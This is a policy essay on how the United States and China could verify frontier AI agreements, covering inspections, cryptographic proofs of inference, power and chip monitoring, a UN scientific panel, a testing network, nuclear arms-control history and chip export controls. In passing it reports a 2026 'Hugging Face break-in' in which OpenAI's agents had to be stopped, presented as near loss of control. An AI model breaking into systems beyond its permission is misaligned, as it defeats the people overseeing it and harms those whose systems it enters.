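On 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the non-profit Safe AI Forum published a paper by Chinese and Western researchers. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine how to turn a general aim into a concrete claim that an outsider can check. "We are developing AI responsibly" is not such a claim. Amodo gives three that are:

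- These chips are only running finished models and are not training new ones.
- The model running here is one that has passed certain tests.
- This training run is using the code and data that both sides agreed on.

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that the methods vary in maturity. These categories help sort the methods other researchers have studied.

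Oversight relies on people with access. Inspectors can count chips, read records and interview staff, much as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear sites, and evaluators embedded in a company can follow its work for longer. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable now, but inspections are labour-intensive and cannot show what happens between visits. Employees can report some of what inspectors miss. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reports that three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million after a $415 million settlement. A treaty could offer similar rewards, although an employee who reports a government's secret project risks far more than losing their job.

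Many national rules rely on developers to report on themselves, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) does not treat self-reporting as a replacement for outside checks. A newer idea is to have an AI system read a company's secret records, report only whether the company had kept the agreement, and then erase its memory. Both sides would first have to trust the AI system, so the problem of trust would remain.

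Proof-based methods use mathematics to replace some of that trust. Lawfare describes how one party can run an agreed program on its private data and show the other the result, with evidence that it used the right program and data. The other party learns only the result. Dong makes a Chinese case for such methods in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, arguing that records of what a model did should not stay with the developer alone. Support from both countries matters because neither is likely to accept a method that only the other trusts.

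A recent example is FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic and its partners released in November 2026. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one model without revealing the model's weights. It can then attach to each reply a proof that this model wrote it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that checking the proof of a reply to a 1,024-token request (a token is a word or part of a word) takes about 17 seconds. Producing the proofs takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally. Anthropic says such proofs could help to check compliance with pacing rules, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). They would support Amodo's second claim, but they would not show how the developer trained the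 model or what its other chips are doing.

Re-running part of the work is cheaper than proving all of it. An inspector repeats a random sample of a data centre's jobs on a trusted computer and compares the results. The Institute for Progress likens this to a tax audit, which deters cheating without checking every receipt. Suppose a data centre runs a million jobs a day and 1,000 of them break the rules. If inspectors repeat one job in every 1,000, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one violation on the first day and 99.9% within a week. These figures assume complete records and a test that never misses a bad job. But even a test that took months to detect cheating would satisfy Fearon's condition in many cases. In the earlier example, where cheating was very profitable, a deal held as long as detection took less than 18 months.

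Infrastructure-based methods use the chips, buildings and power supply. Training tends to draw more power than inference (running a finished model) and produces large, coordinated peaks, so a meter can help to tell them apart. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training correctly 95% of the time in tests where nobody was trying to deceive it. Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false if violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 data centres are secretly training models, and the software is right 95% of the time both for those sites and for the rest. It will flag nine or ten of the sites that are training models and about 50 that are not, so roughly five alarms in six will be false. Inspectors would have to visit the flagged sites to find out which alarms were real.

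A chip can also help to show its location. A trusted server sends it a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is near the server. One estimate puts the cost of such a system, with a few dozen servers around the world, below $1 million over several years. Chips that reliably report their own activity are further off. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that can confirm what code is running, but in the designs Ansari reviewed, it did not work across many chips at once, and a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands.

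### How long would the tools take?

Most of the ratings in the table come from Ansari's review. The entries for re-running work and for proofs of replies draw on Amodo and Help Net Security.

| Approach | Method | State of development in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Data centre inspections | Usable now | Right of entry and trained inspectors |
| Proof | Re-running a sample of work | Pilot on one rack of chips | Tests at the scale of a data centre |
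| Proof | Showing which model wrote a reply | Working prototype | Lower cost |
| Proof | Showing how a developer trained a model | Needs research | Secure methods that work on frontier training runs |
| Infrastructure | Power monitoring | Usable now to find large sites | A reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Infrastructure | Locating chips by signal timing | Needs engineering, but no basic research | A network of trusted servers |
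| Infrastructure | Chips that count their own operations | Needs research | Six to eight years or more of development and rollout |

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025, concludes that states could check many agreements without speculative technology, some of them with existing hardware. It also concludes that, with serious effort, states could check rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years. This is shorter than Ansari's estimate of six to eight years, probably largely because engineers can attach a meter to an existing data centre without waiting for companies to design, make and sell a new generation of chips.

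Both estimates run from the date the work is properly funded. Whether verification is "ready" also depends on how many methods governments use together. Researchers at RAND want at least six layers of checks, including network monitoring and interviews with staff, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026). If six independent methods each had a 40% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 95% of the time. With three methods, the figure would be 78%. Governments could therefore begin with several mediocre tools instead of waiting for an excellent one, as long as the tools do not all fail for the same reason.

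### Paying for research before there is a treaty

The Institute for Progress wants the United States to develop verification without waiting for an agreement. At the centre of its plan is an AI Verification Consortium, which industry would lead jointly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI institute. The consortium would decide what governments need to check and by when, and would give grants to technical teams. It would also organise four larger projects:

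1. Shared test clusters, where researchers could try out verification devices and attempt to break them. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good cluster might cost tens of millions, so few research teams can afford their own.
2. Small prizes for well-defined problems, such as making cryptographic proofs cheaper.
3. A contest in which AI companies or national institutes would each receive a small cluster and make mock agreements with one another. They could win money by breaking an agreement undetected or by proving that another team had broken one.
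4. A pilot data centre that outsiders could check completely, to show that the separate tools work together at a reasonable cost.

Two government research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would run their own programmes. Intelligence agencies would improve their ability to find foreign data centres and monitor their activity, because a meter in a declared data centre is of little use if another data centre is kept secret. The agencies would also provide a fallback if governments made a deal before the other tools were ready.

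Some evidence suggests that prizes work on this kind of problem. The ZPrize competitions paid out more than $4 million for faster cryptographic proofs, and average improvements ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times. Gains of that size would cut FlashProve's overhead from 72 times to between about 6 and 31 times. This could be too hopeful, because its designers may already have made the easiest improvements. Even an overhead of six times would be too high to prove every reply, but it would be tolerable for a random sample.

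The research programme can be worth its cost even if a treaty is unlikely. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times in November that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If the programme cost $500 million and a good treaty would be worth $100 billion, the programme would pay for itself by raising the chance of that treaty by half a percentage point.

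A harder choice is whether to develop the tools with China. The Institute for Progress concedes that American government involvement could make other countries trust the technology less, and that ideally several governments would take part in the research or at least be able to see it. It still puts speed first because it considers the work urgent. China has already objected to one American idea of this kind, rebuking Nvidia in 2025 after US lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely, according to Free Times. If Beijing believed a verification device would let the US disable its chips, finishing the device two years sooner would gain nothing.

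The choice is easier for software than for hardware. Anthropic published FlashProve's code under an open licence, with a formal description of what its proofs guarantee. Chinese researchers can study it or write their own version without any agreement between Washington and Beijing. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formal description and the running code match exactly, so researchers would need to check this themselves. A sealed device is harder to trust because its design does not show what is inside the installed unit. Joint work on hardware is therefore worth some delay. For instance, each side could supply a batch of identical devices and let the other pick some at random to take apart before installing the rest.

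The US-China dialogue could help without slowing the American programme much. The Institute for Progress suggests that the two governments discuss which tools they might use, and whether to inspect each other directly or rely on a third party. If they settled those questions, engineers could avoid building tools that one side would refuse. Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could conduct research that both trust.

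### What happened in nuclear arms control

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit doubtful sites, but every visit was also an opportunity to spy. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government would tolerate, which no instrument could settle.

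The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from outside. It left out underground tests, which were harder to detect. The treaty was worthwhile because it greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did much less to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground and carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Negotiators did not complete a ban on all tests until 33 years later, in 1996, and it has never entered into force.

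The United States paid for verification research before the treaty gave it a limit to check, although serious talks were already under way. It began Project Vela, its programme for detecting nuclear explosions, in 1959 and launched the first Vela satellites in October 1963, a week after the treaty took effect. The Institute for Progress cites Vela as a model for its own plan, but in 2026 the United States and China were not negotiating limits on AI development.

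A later treaty set a limit before verification was ready. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but the treaty did not take effect until 1990, largely because the United States wanted better ways to measure Soviet explosions. Both countries said they would respect the cap in the meantime, and the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding it. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. This Joint Verification Experiment, which Amodo cites as an inspiration, helped the two sides agree on new inspection rules. The limit probably restrained both countries for 16 years without proper verification, but there was constant suspicion.

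Intrusive inspection came with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Inspectors visited bases, watched soldiers destroy missiles and kept a permanent watch outside a factory in each country. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes how inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had the same first stage.

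This change came from political willingness rather than better instruments. Soviet leaders had resisted intrusive inspections for decades, but Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them. Washington then dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time, partly because it did not want Soviet inspectors at sensitive American sites. American AI companies may be similarly reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into their data centres. Once Moscow and Washington were willing to open sites, they worked out the details of verification together with the limits.

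Help Net Security argues that AI gives off no signal comparable to those neutrons, because nothing outside a model shows whether it will escalate a conflict or disobey an order. That is true of a model's behaviour, but data centres take up land, use electricity and contain chips that an inspector can count. A limit on training is therefore easier to check than a rule about military decisions, and closer to a limit on missiles. The understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen, on keeping humans involved in major military operations, is the kind that is hardest to check.

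### Starting with what governments can already check

The United States and China could begin with limits on AI that each can observe the other keeping, as the superpowers did in 1963 with nuclear tests. Of the ten verification methods that Wasil and colleagues list, five need little or no permission from the country under suspicion: satellite and heat images, whistleblowers, energy data, customs records and financial intelligence. These are better at finding large data centres than at showing what happens inside them. Four commitments could be verified with methods that are ready or nearly ready.

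| Possible first commitment | How the other side could check | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Declare all data centres above a certain size | Satellite images, power use and customs records | Smaller sites |
| Announce very large training runs in advance | Computing logs and visits to declared sites | Smaller runs and research |
| Stop all training at certain named sites | Inspectors and power meters | Every other site |
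| Ensure that released models refuse to help make biological weapons | Testing the released models | Models that companies use only internally |

The first commitment would need help from other countries. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand, so a deal that covered only sites in the United States and China would miss some of the most important computing. The third commitment would be easier to verify than a cap in one respect. If a site may do no training at all, any sign of training is a violation, whereas inspectors who enforce a cap have to measure how much has taken place. The INF Treaty had the same advantage, since even one banned missile was a violation.

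A War on the Rocks article examines a version of the second commitment in which the two countries would have to declare any training run above an agreed size. This is a weaker bargain than a cap because development could continue, but each side would be less afraid of a surprise. According to the article, the deal should work best when neither side is sure that a short lead would last. A leading country that thought its lead could become permanent would lose by giving warning. Trump's confidence in the American position makes even this modest deal harder.

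Such an agreement could leave out the most dangerous activity, as the 1963 treaty left out underground tests. Many of the people who want to slow AI development worry most about companies using AI to automate AI research, which happens internally, with models the public never sees. Declaring data centres would not restrict this research. Like a hotline, the agreement might also take the place of harder steps. Governments could reduce this danger by setting a date for adding further commitments and listing the tools each one needs. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN brief favours a similar progression, from tracking compute to systems built into the hardware.

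Waiting for complete verification would probably be worse, because the standard for "complete" can keep rising. War on the Rocks points out that better monitoring reveals more secrets, protecting those secrets leaves more doubt, and opponents of a treaty can use that doubt to demand more monitoring. Better tools could have narrowed the gap between three inspections and seven, but someone still had to decide how much doubt was acceptable. The American and Chinese governments could begin discussing that question for AI now, while engineers are still developing the verification tools.

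## Which permanent bodies should come first: a scientific panel, a testing network or an agency?

To debate how much doubt to accept, governments need people who keep working between summits. This work could be divided among three permanent bodies. A scientific panel reviews research and explains what the evidence shows. A testing network runs tests, compares methods and agrees on how to measure models. An international AI agency would set standards and eventually carry out inspections to check whether states follow them.

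The panel and the network already exist, but neither has the full support of both leading AI powers.

| Body | What it needs before it can work | What it makes possible next | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Independent experts and research to review | A common account of the risks | Voted against appointing the members | Broadly supportive |
| Testing network | National institutes with skilled staff and access to models | Test results that mean the same in every country | Member | Not a member |
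| International AI agency | Agreed standards, a right of entry, inspectors and a budget | Inspections and formal findings of violations | Did not sign the September 2026 call to explore one | Did not sign it either |

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, with at most two from any country. They publish an annual report, and shorter briefs when they think one is necessary. The report must be relevant to policy without recommending any, and must exclude military AI. The members review existing research, so they depend on others to test models.

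The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel and the UN Global Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, while China's delegate wanted the panel to concentrate on helping countries build their own capacity. The panel nevertheless includes two American and two Chinese researchers.

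The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, four months after the panel first met. Its main point about governance is that governments face an "evidence dilemma": they need evidence before they make large decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that few have any measure of whether they work. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. The panel also listed questions that science cannot yet settle, such as how much AI raises the risk that terrorists will cause a pandemic.

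The UN panel's work partly overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, which Britain led 28 countries and the EU in launching in 2023 (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel also cites the report's 2026 edition for the evidence dilemma. A government that distrusts the report will therefore not get a fully independent second opinion from the panel. The two differ mainly in scope and audience. The report concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the panel also covers jobs, health, languages and human rights, and presents its findings to a meeting open to every UN member.

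The panel showed that it can work quickly by publishing a brief on the Hugging Face break-in two months after OpenAI disclosed it. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system that has a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that all three came together that summer. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

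The UN's AI panel can work faster than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports take six or seven years, partly because governments help to choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, makes this comparison in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the AI panel's work, but richer countries fiercely opposed it. The panel gained speed and independence as a result, but no government has approved what it publishes, so any government can ignore it without contradicting itself.

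Given how fast AI changes, speed is probably worth that drawback. A six-year cycle that began in 2020 would have missed every frontier model now in use. But the panel's position is not very secure. It relies on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, and four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Members' terms run until February 2029, but the Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate at a review in 2027.

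### Does shared science lead to agreement?

The Carnegie paper uses the example of climate change to suggest that a shared scientific understanding is an important first step towards collective action, but the dates support only part of this claim.

| Year | Step | Years after the panel began |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Governments create the IPCC | 0 |
| 1992 | They adopt a framework convention with general aims | 4 |
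| 1997 | The Kyoto Protocol sets binding targets for industrialised countries | 9 |
| 2005 | Kyoto takes effect | 17 |
| 2015 | In the Paris Agreement, almost every state agrees to set its own target | 27 |

The IPCC's first report, published in 1990, helped start talks on the UN climate convention, which governments agreed on within two years. So a scientific panel can help produce a framework fairly quickly. Limiting emissions proved harder. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it, and China had no binding target under it. By 2015, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 50% above their 1990 level.

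That delay arose mainly because cutting emissions was expensive and each country preferred that others pay. Scientific doubt explains little of it. CFCs, by contrast, had substitutes, so governments could adopt the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still working out what had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. Judging by these two cases, the cost of a limit matters more than the degree of scientific agreement, and a limit on frontier AI would be costly.

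The IPCC also started with better data. Scientists had measured carbon dioxide continuously on Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958, so the IPCC inherited thirty years of readings that nobody seriously disputed. The AI panel calls methods for evaluating models underdeveloped, and the institutions that could assess them independently "embryonic". Its members can review only the tests that somebody has already run. This is a reason to build up testing alongside the panel, or even before it.

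A panel that persuades only one side can also weaken that side's bargaining position. In the earlier racing example, two evenly matched states that both put the chance of disaster at 20% would each accept a share of 40. Suppose a scientific panel convinces A that the chance is 40%, while B ignores it. A will now accept 30, but B will still accept no less than 40. There is more to share than before, but A is in a weaker position because it is more frightened. A government that foresees this has a reason to sound sceptical in public, whatever its own scientists believe. If the panel persuades both governments, neither gains an advantage.

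The panel can still be useful, especially if it produces findings that American and Chinese scientists have checked together and that their governments find hard to dismiss. Such findings would do more for an agreement than another general warning. Bengio separates what scientists know about AI risk from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and says that experts still disagree about the extrapolation, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. The panel's ban on military subjects is a more serious problem, because military advantage is one of the main reasons the two countries are racing.

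### The testing network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government.

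The new name leaves out "safety", a word the American institute had dropped from its own name earlier that year. The network now presents its work as measurement science that helps businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence. That is a narrower ambition, but it has probably helped keep the United States in a group it might otherwise have left.

So far, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have tested their evaluation methods more than they have tested models. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, through three public benchmarks covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. The teams met weekly and recorded every choice they made, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long an answer could be. The network then compared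 how those choices had affected the scores.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which tested models in different languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that a model's safeguards can hold up better in one language than in another, and that AI graders do not always agree with human ones. A third exercise, in July 2025, examined AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

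No threshold can work without these exercises. Suppose several countries agree to stop any model that completes more than half of a set of dangerous tasks, and a model succeeds at each task 30% of the time. An institute that allows one attempt per task will report a score of 30% and clear the model, while one that allows three will report about 66%, if the attempts are independent, and stop it. Both measurements are correct, but if one institute is American and the other Chinese, each government will suspect the other of choosing the method that suits it.

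The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. The guidance explains how evaluators should define what they want to find out, choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and record what they did. The network finished it 20 months after its first meeting. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would have grown 7 to 32 times longer over those 20 months. Members are now turning to agents, which they find harder to test than plain models. Several basic questions also remain open, including how much evaluators should disclose. Canada's institute wants them to be as transparent as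 possible but to withhold details that could help somebody build a weapon.

The network's speed limits it less than China's absence does. Members can test the best Chinese models without permission because Chinese companies publish the weights. But they cannot test models that those companies have not released, and Chinese scientists have no part in choosing the methods. If the network found a Chinese model dangerous, the Chinese government could reasonably reply that it had never agreed to the test. The conditional treaty described earlier has the same gap.

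Washington would find it hard to accept China as a full member, partly because the members discuss how to test for cyberattacks and biological weapons. But the first joint exercise used public benchmarks and a model that anyone could download, so American and Chinese evaluators could repeat it without sharing secrets and learn how much their methods differ.

### Why the UN did not recommend an agency in 2024

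The panel and the Global Dialogue grew out of a temporary advisory body that the UN Secretary-General convened in 2023, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed these two and several other light arrangements, including an exchange for AI standards and a fund for poorer countries. The advisory body also considered an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, but did not recommend one, in effect judging that the risks were then too uncertain and varied to justify it. It concluded that such an agency might become necessary if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

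They did name possible triggers for thinking again:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain
- systems at large that nobody can trace to a person, company or state
- signs of superintelligence

They also warned that waiting for a threat to appear might leave the world too late to respond.

The Hugging Face incident came close to meeting the first trigger, although people did stop OpenAI's agents and could trace them to the company. People can disagree about whether it met the trigger, and the UN has given nobody the job of deciding. The scientific panel can describe an incident, but its mandate does not allow it to declare that an agency is now needed. The Global Dialogue can discuss the panel's findings but has no power to act on them.

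On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Support later grew to more than 30 countries. The original signatories did not include the United States or China, nor Britain, France, Japan or South Korea, which are all members of the testing network.

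The wording is cautious, since agreeing to "explore" an institution commits nobody to building one. The two leaders behind the appeal also disagree about where to put it. President Alexander Stubb of Finland would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the plan merely because the UN is involved. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hopes the G7 and G20 will take up the subject, because they are smaller and more focused. SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져* relays both views from interviews.

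### How long did the IAEA take?

Chesterman and Hall want governments to start building an agency now. In September 2026, a candidate to lead the UN called for AI rules like those for nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The usual model is the IAEA, which took decades to become the inspectorate that people have in mind.

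| Year | What happened | Equivalent year for an AI agency founded in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | The United States proposes the Baruch Plan, which fails | |
| 1957 | The IAEA opens | 2027 |
| 1968 | States sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 2038 |
| Early 1970s | Inspections begin to cover all nuclear material in states that have given up the bomb | Early 2040s |
| 1997 | A new protocol gives inspectors wider access | 2067 |

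The Baruch Plan would have started with the strongest powers, giving an international organisation control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that apply nuclear history to AI. According to some of them, the plan failed because of growing Cold War tension, secrecy and worries about sovereignty. According to one, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. China would probably see an AI agency that froze the American lead the same way.

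The IAEA began with much less. It promoted nuclear energy, and for years it could inspect only the plants and materials that states placed under its supervision, often because a foreign supplier insisted. This limited role allowed it to open eleven years before states signed the treaty it now polices. When they negotiated that treaty, they could give the inspections to an organisation that already had inspectors, methods and a governing board. This is the best historical argument for founding an agency early, because it shows that states can create one before they agree on the limits it will check.

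The same history is also discouraging, because eleven years is a very long time in AI. At the rate given earlier, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance will fall by a factor of about 300,000 between 2027 and 2038. The early agency also did not bring about the treaty. In Hatz's review, the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux argues that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. He thinks a similar deal on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would look like.

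Even the IAEA's later improvements came after failures. In 1991 inspectors in Iraq discovered a secret weapons programme that routine visits had missed, and the 1997 protocol was largely a response. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The IAEA then inspected the sites and reported Iran to the UN Security Council, because it cannot punish countries itself. If an AI agency worked the same way, the United States and China would not have to fear Security Council sanctions, because each can veto them.

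Other regimes followed a different order. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and its inspectorate began routine inspections that year. Its designers could copy the IAEA, and they were banning weapons that few governments still wanted. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate. Founding an agency before a treaty seems most useful when states accept that a technology needs supervision but cannot yet agree on limits, which is roughly where many governments stand on AI. The United States, however, does not yet accept even supervision by an international body.

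### One body or several?

A single agency would have clear advantages. One body would handle test results, incident reports and inspections, and a small country could follow the whole subject by sending staff to one organisation instead of a dozen. Companies would deal with one set of standards. A charter would settle in advance who may call a meeting and who may demand information. The UN panel described the present meetings and forums as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and the gap between the panel and any political decision illustrates the problem.

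Founders of one central agency have to settle most of the difficult questions before it can open. They need to choose its members, voting rules and powers while the United States objects even to a panel that only writes reports. Several linked bodies can start separately, each with the states that are willing. Suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of accepting any given body, and each decision is independent. One central agency then has a 25% chance of including both. With three separate bodies, the chance that both countries join at least one is higher, at 58%, but the chance that they join all three, and so complete the system, is less than 2%. Both differences from the single agency would shrink if a government that rejects one body tends to reject the others.

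The table at the start of this section shows a practical reason to begin with several bodies. China supports the panel but does not belong to the testing network, and the United States belongs to the network but opposes the panel. If governments merged the two now, they would risk losing China's support for the panel and the United States' membership in the network.

Separate bodies can also become rivals. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025 and plans to base it in Shanghai. At its first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and called for fair access to computing power and models, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. The organisation's appeal is access more than oversight. If it later certified models, developers could choose the more lenient of two authorities. A shared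 testing method would make that harder, because anyone could compare the results.

Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* argues that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a better model than the IAEA, because AI, like flying, is already part of daily life and necessarily crosses borders. ICAO sets common standards, and national authorities enforce them by licensing pilots and aircraft. ICAO is also a useful example of sequencing. States signed its founding convention in 1944, and a provisional organisation worked from 1945 until the treaty took effect in 1947. Compulsory audits of national regulators began only in 1999. The comparison is limited because an AI developer may well gain an advantage by taking more risks, whereas no airline gains one by flying more dangerous planes than its rivals.

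Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, proposes something similar in a December 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*. He sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI, and wants a dedicated international body to set standards, like the boards that do this for global finance. Such a body would require less of governments than an inspectorate would, and it could build directly on the network's testing methods. A later agency could then use its standards in inspections. But the standards would be only as effective as the national regulators that applied them, and the United States still has no law that requires frontier developers to submit to outside tests.

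Whether founders choose a central agency or several linked bodies affects the order of their work. For an agency, they have to write the charter first. With linked bodies, they can start with the work that is ready, but they also have to connect the bodies. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes an emerging layered system in which the UN coordinates, standards bodies write technical requirements, governments enforce them and independent evaluators check compliance. It is not yet settled which of these participants may compel the others.

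The missing link between evidence and decision could be small. For example, governments could agree that senior officials must meet within two weeks, and that the scientific panel must send them a brief, if three national institutes independently find that a model has crossed a set threshold. This would require a common test and a secretariat of perhaps a dozen people, but no right to enter data centres. It would perform one of the three functions that the September appeal asked for. An agency could begin with this role, much as the IAEA began with a few supervised plants, and take on inspections if states later agreed to limits.

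The General Assembly will discuss AI informally on 15 December 2026, and the next Global Dialogue follows in May 2027. The review of the panel's mandate later that year is a natural time to propose such a rule. The test would work only if China accepted it, so the evaluators would need to start comparing their methods well before the review.

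## When do export controls and other restrictions help?

A government can impose export controls without the consent of the country it wants to slow down, so it can use them long before a treaty or an agency exists. The United States, for example, has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. But these controls may also make China less willing to negotiate limits later. How much they help depends on how the United States uses the time they gain and whether it would ever lift them in exchange for concessions.

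### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence, for which countries and customers, and how strictly to judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses almost all applications, while under "case-by-case review" the seller has a real chance of approval. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so companies can't avoid them just by moving production abroad.

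These controls are possible because very few companies can carry out certain steps in producing advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips on the open market, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme-ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling those machines to China since 2019, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, therefore makes AI chips with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Industry insiders think only about 40% of those chips work, compared with the usual 80%, so SMIC needs roughly twice as many silicon wafers for the same output.

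A ban on chip exports has an effect within months because it stops new shipments. A ban on exporting chipmaking machines works more slowly, but its effect lasts longer because it limits how many chips a country can make years later. It also makes a chip ban more powerful, because a country that cannot make enough good chips still needs foreign ones.

### From the diffusion framework to the November rule

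The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, the three-tier plan that Leicht discusses, in its last days in January 2025. Until then, exporters had needed licences for advanced chips going to about 40 countries, and for Chinese-owned companies anywhere. The framework would have required licences worldwide and set quotas for most countries outside the top tier. It also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The administration wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, but the framework treated many friendly states as possible smugglers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

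The United States then loosened its policy on chip sales to China. It had banned Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, but soon decided to license it. In January 2026 it moved the stronger H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, as Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains. Each product must pass independent tests in the United States before export, and chips imported for customers outside the country face a 25% tariff. So the government can now earn money from sales it used to refuse on security grounds.

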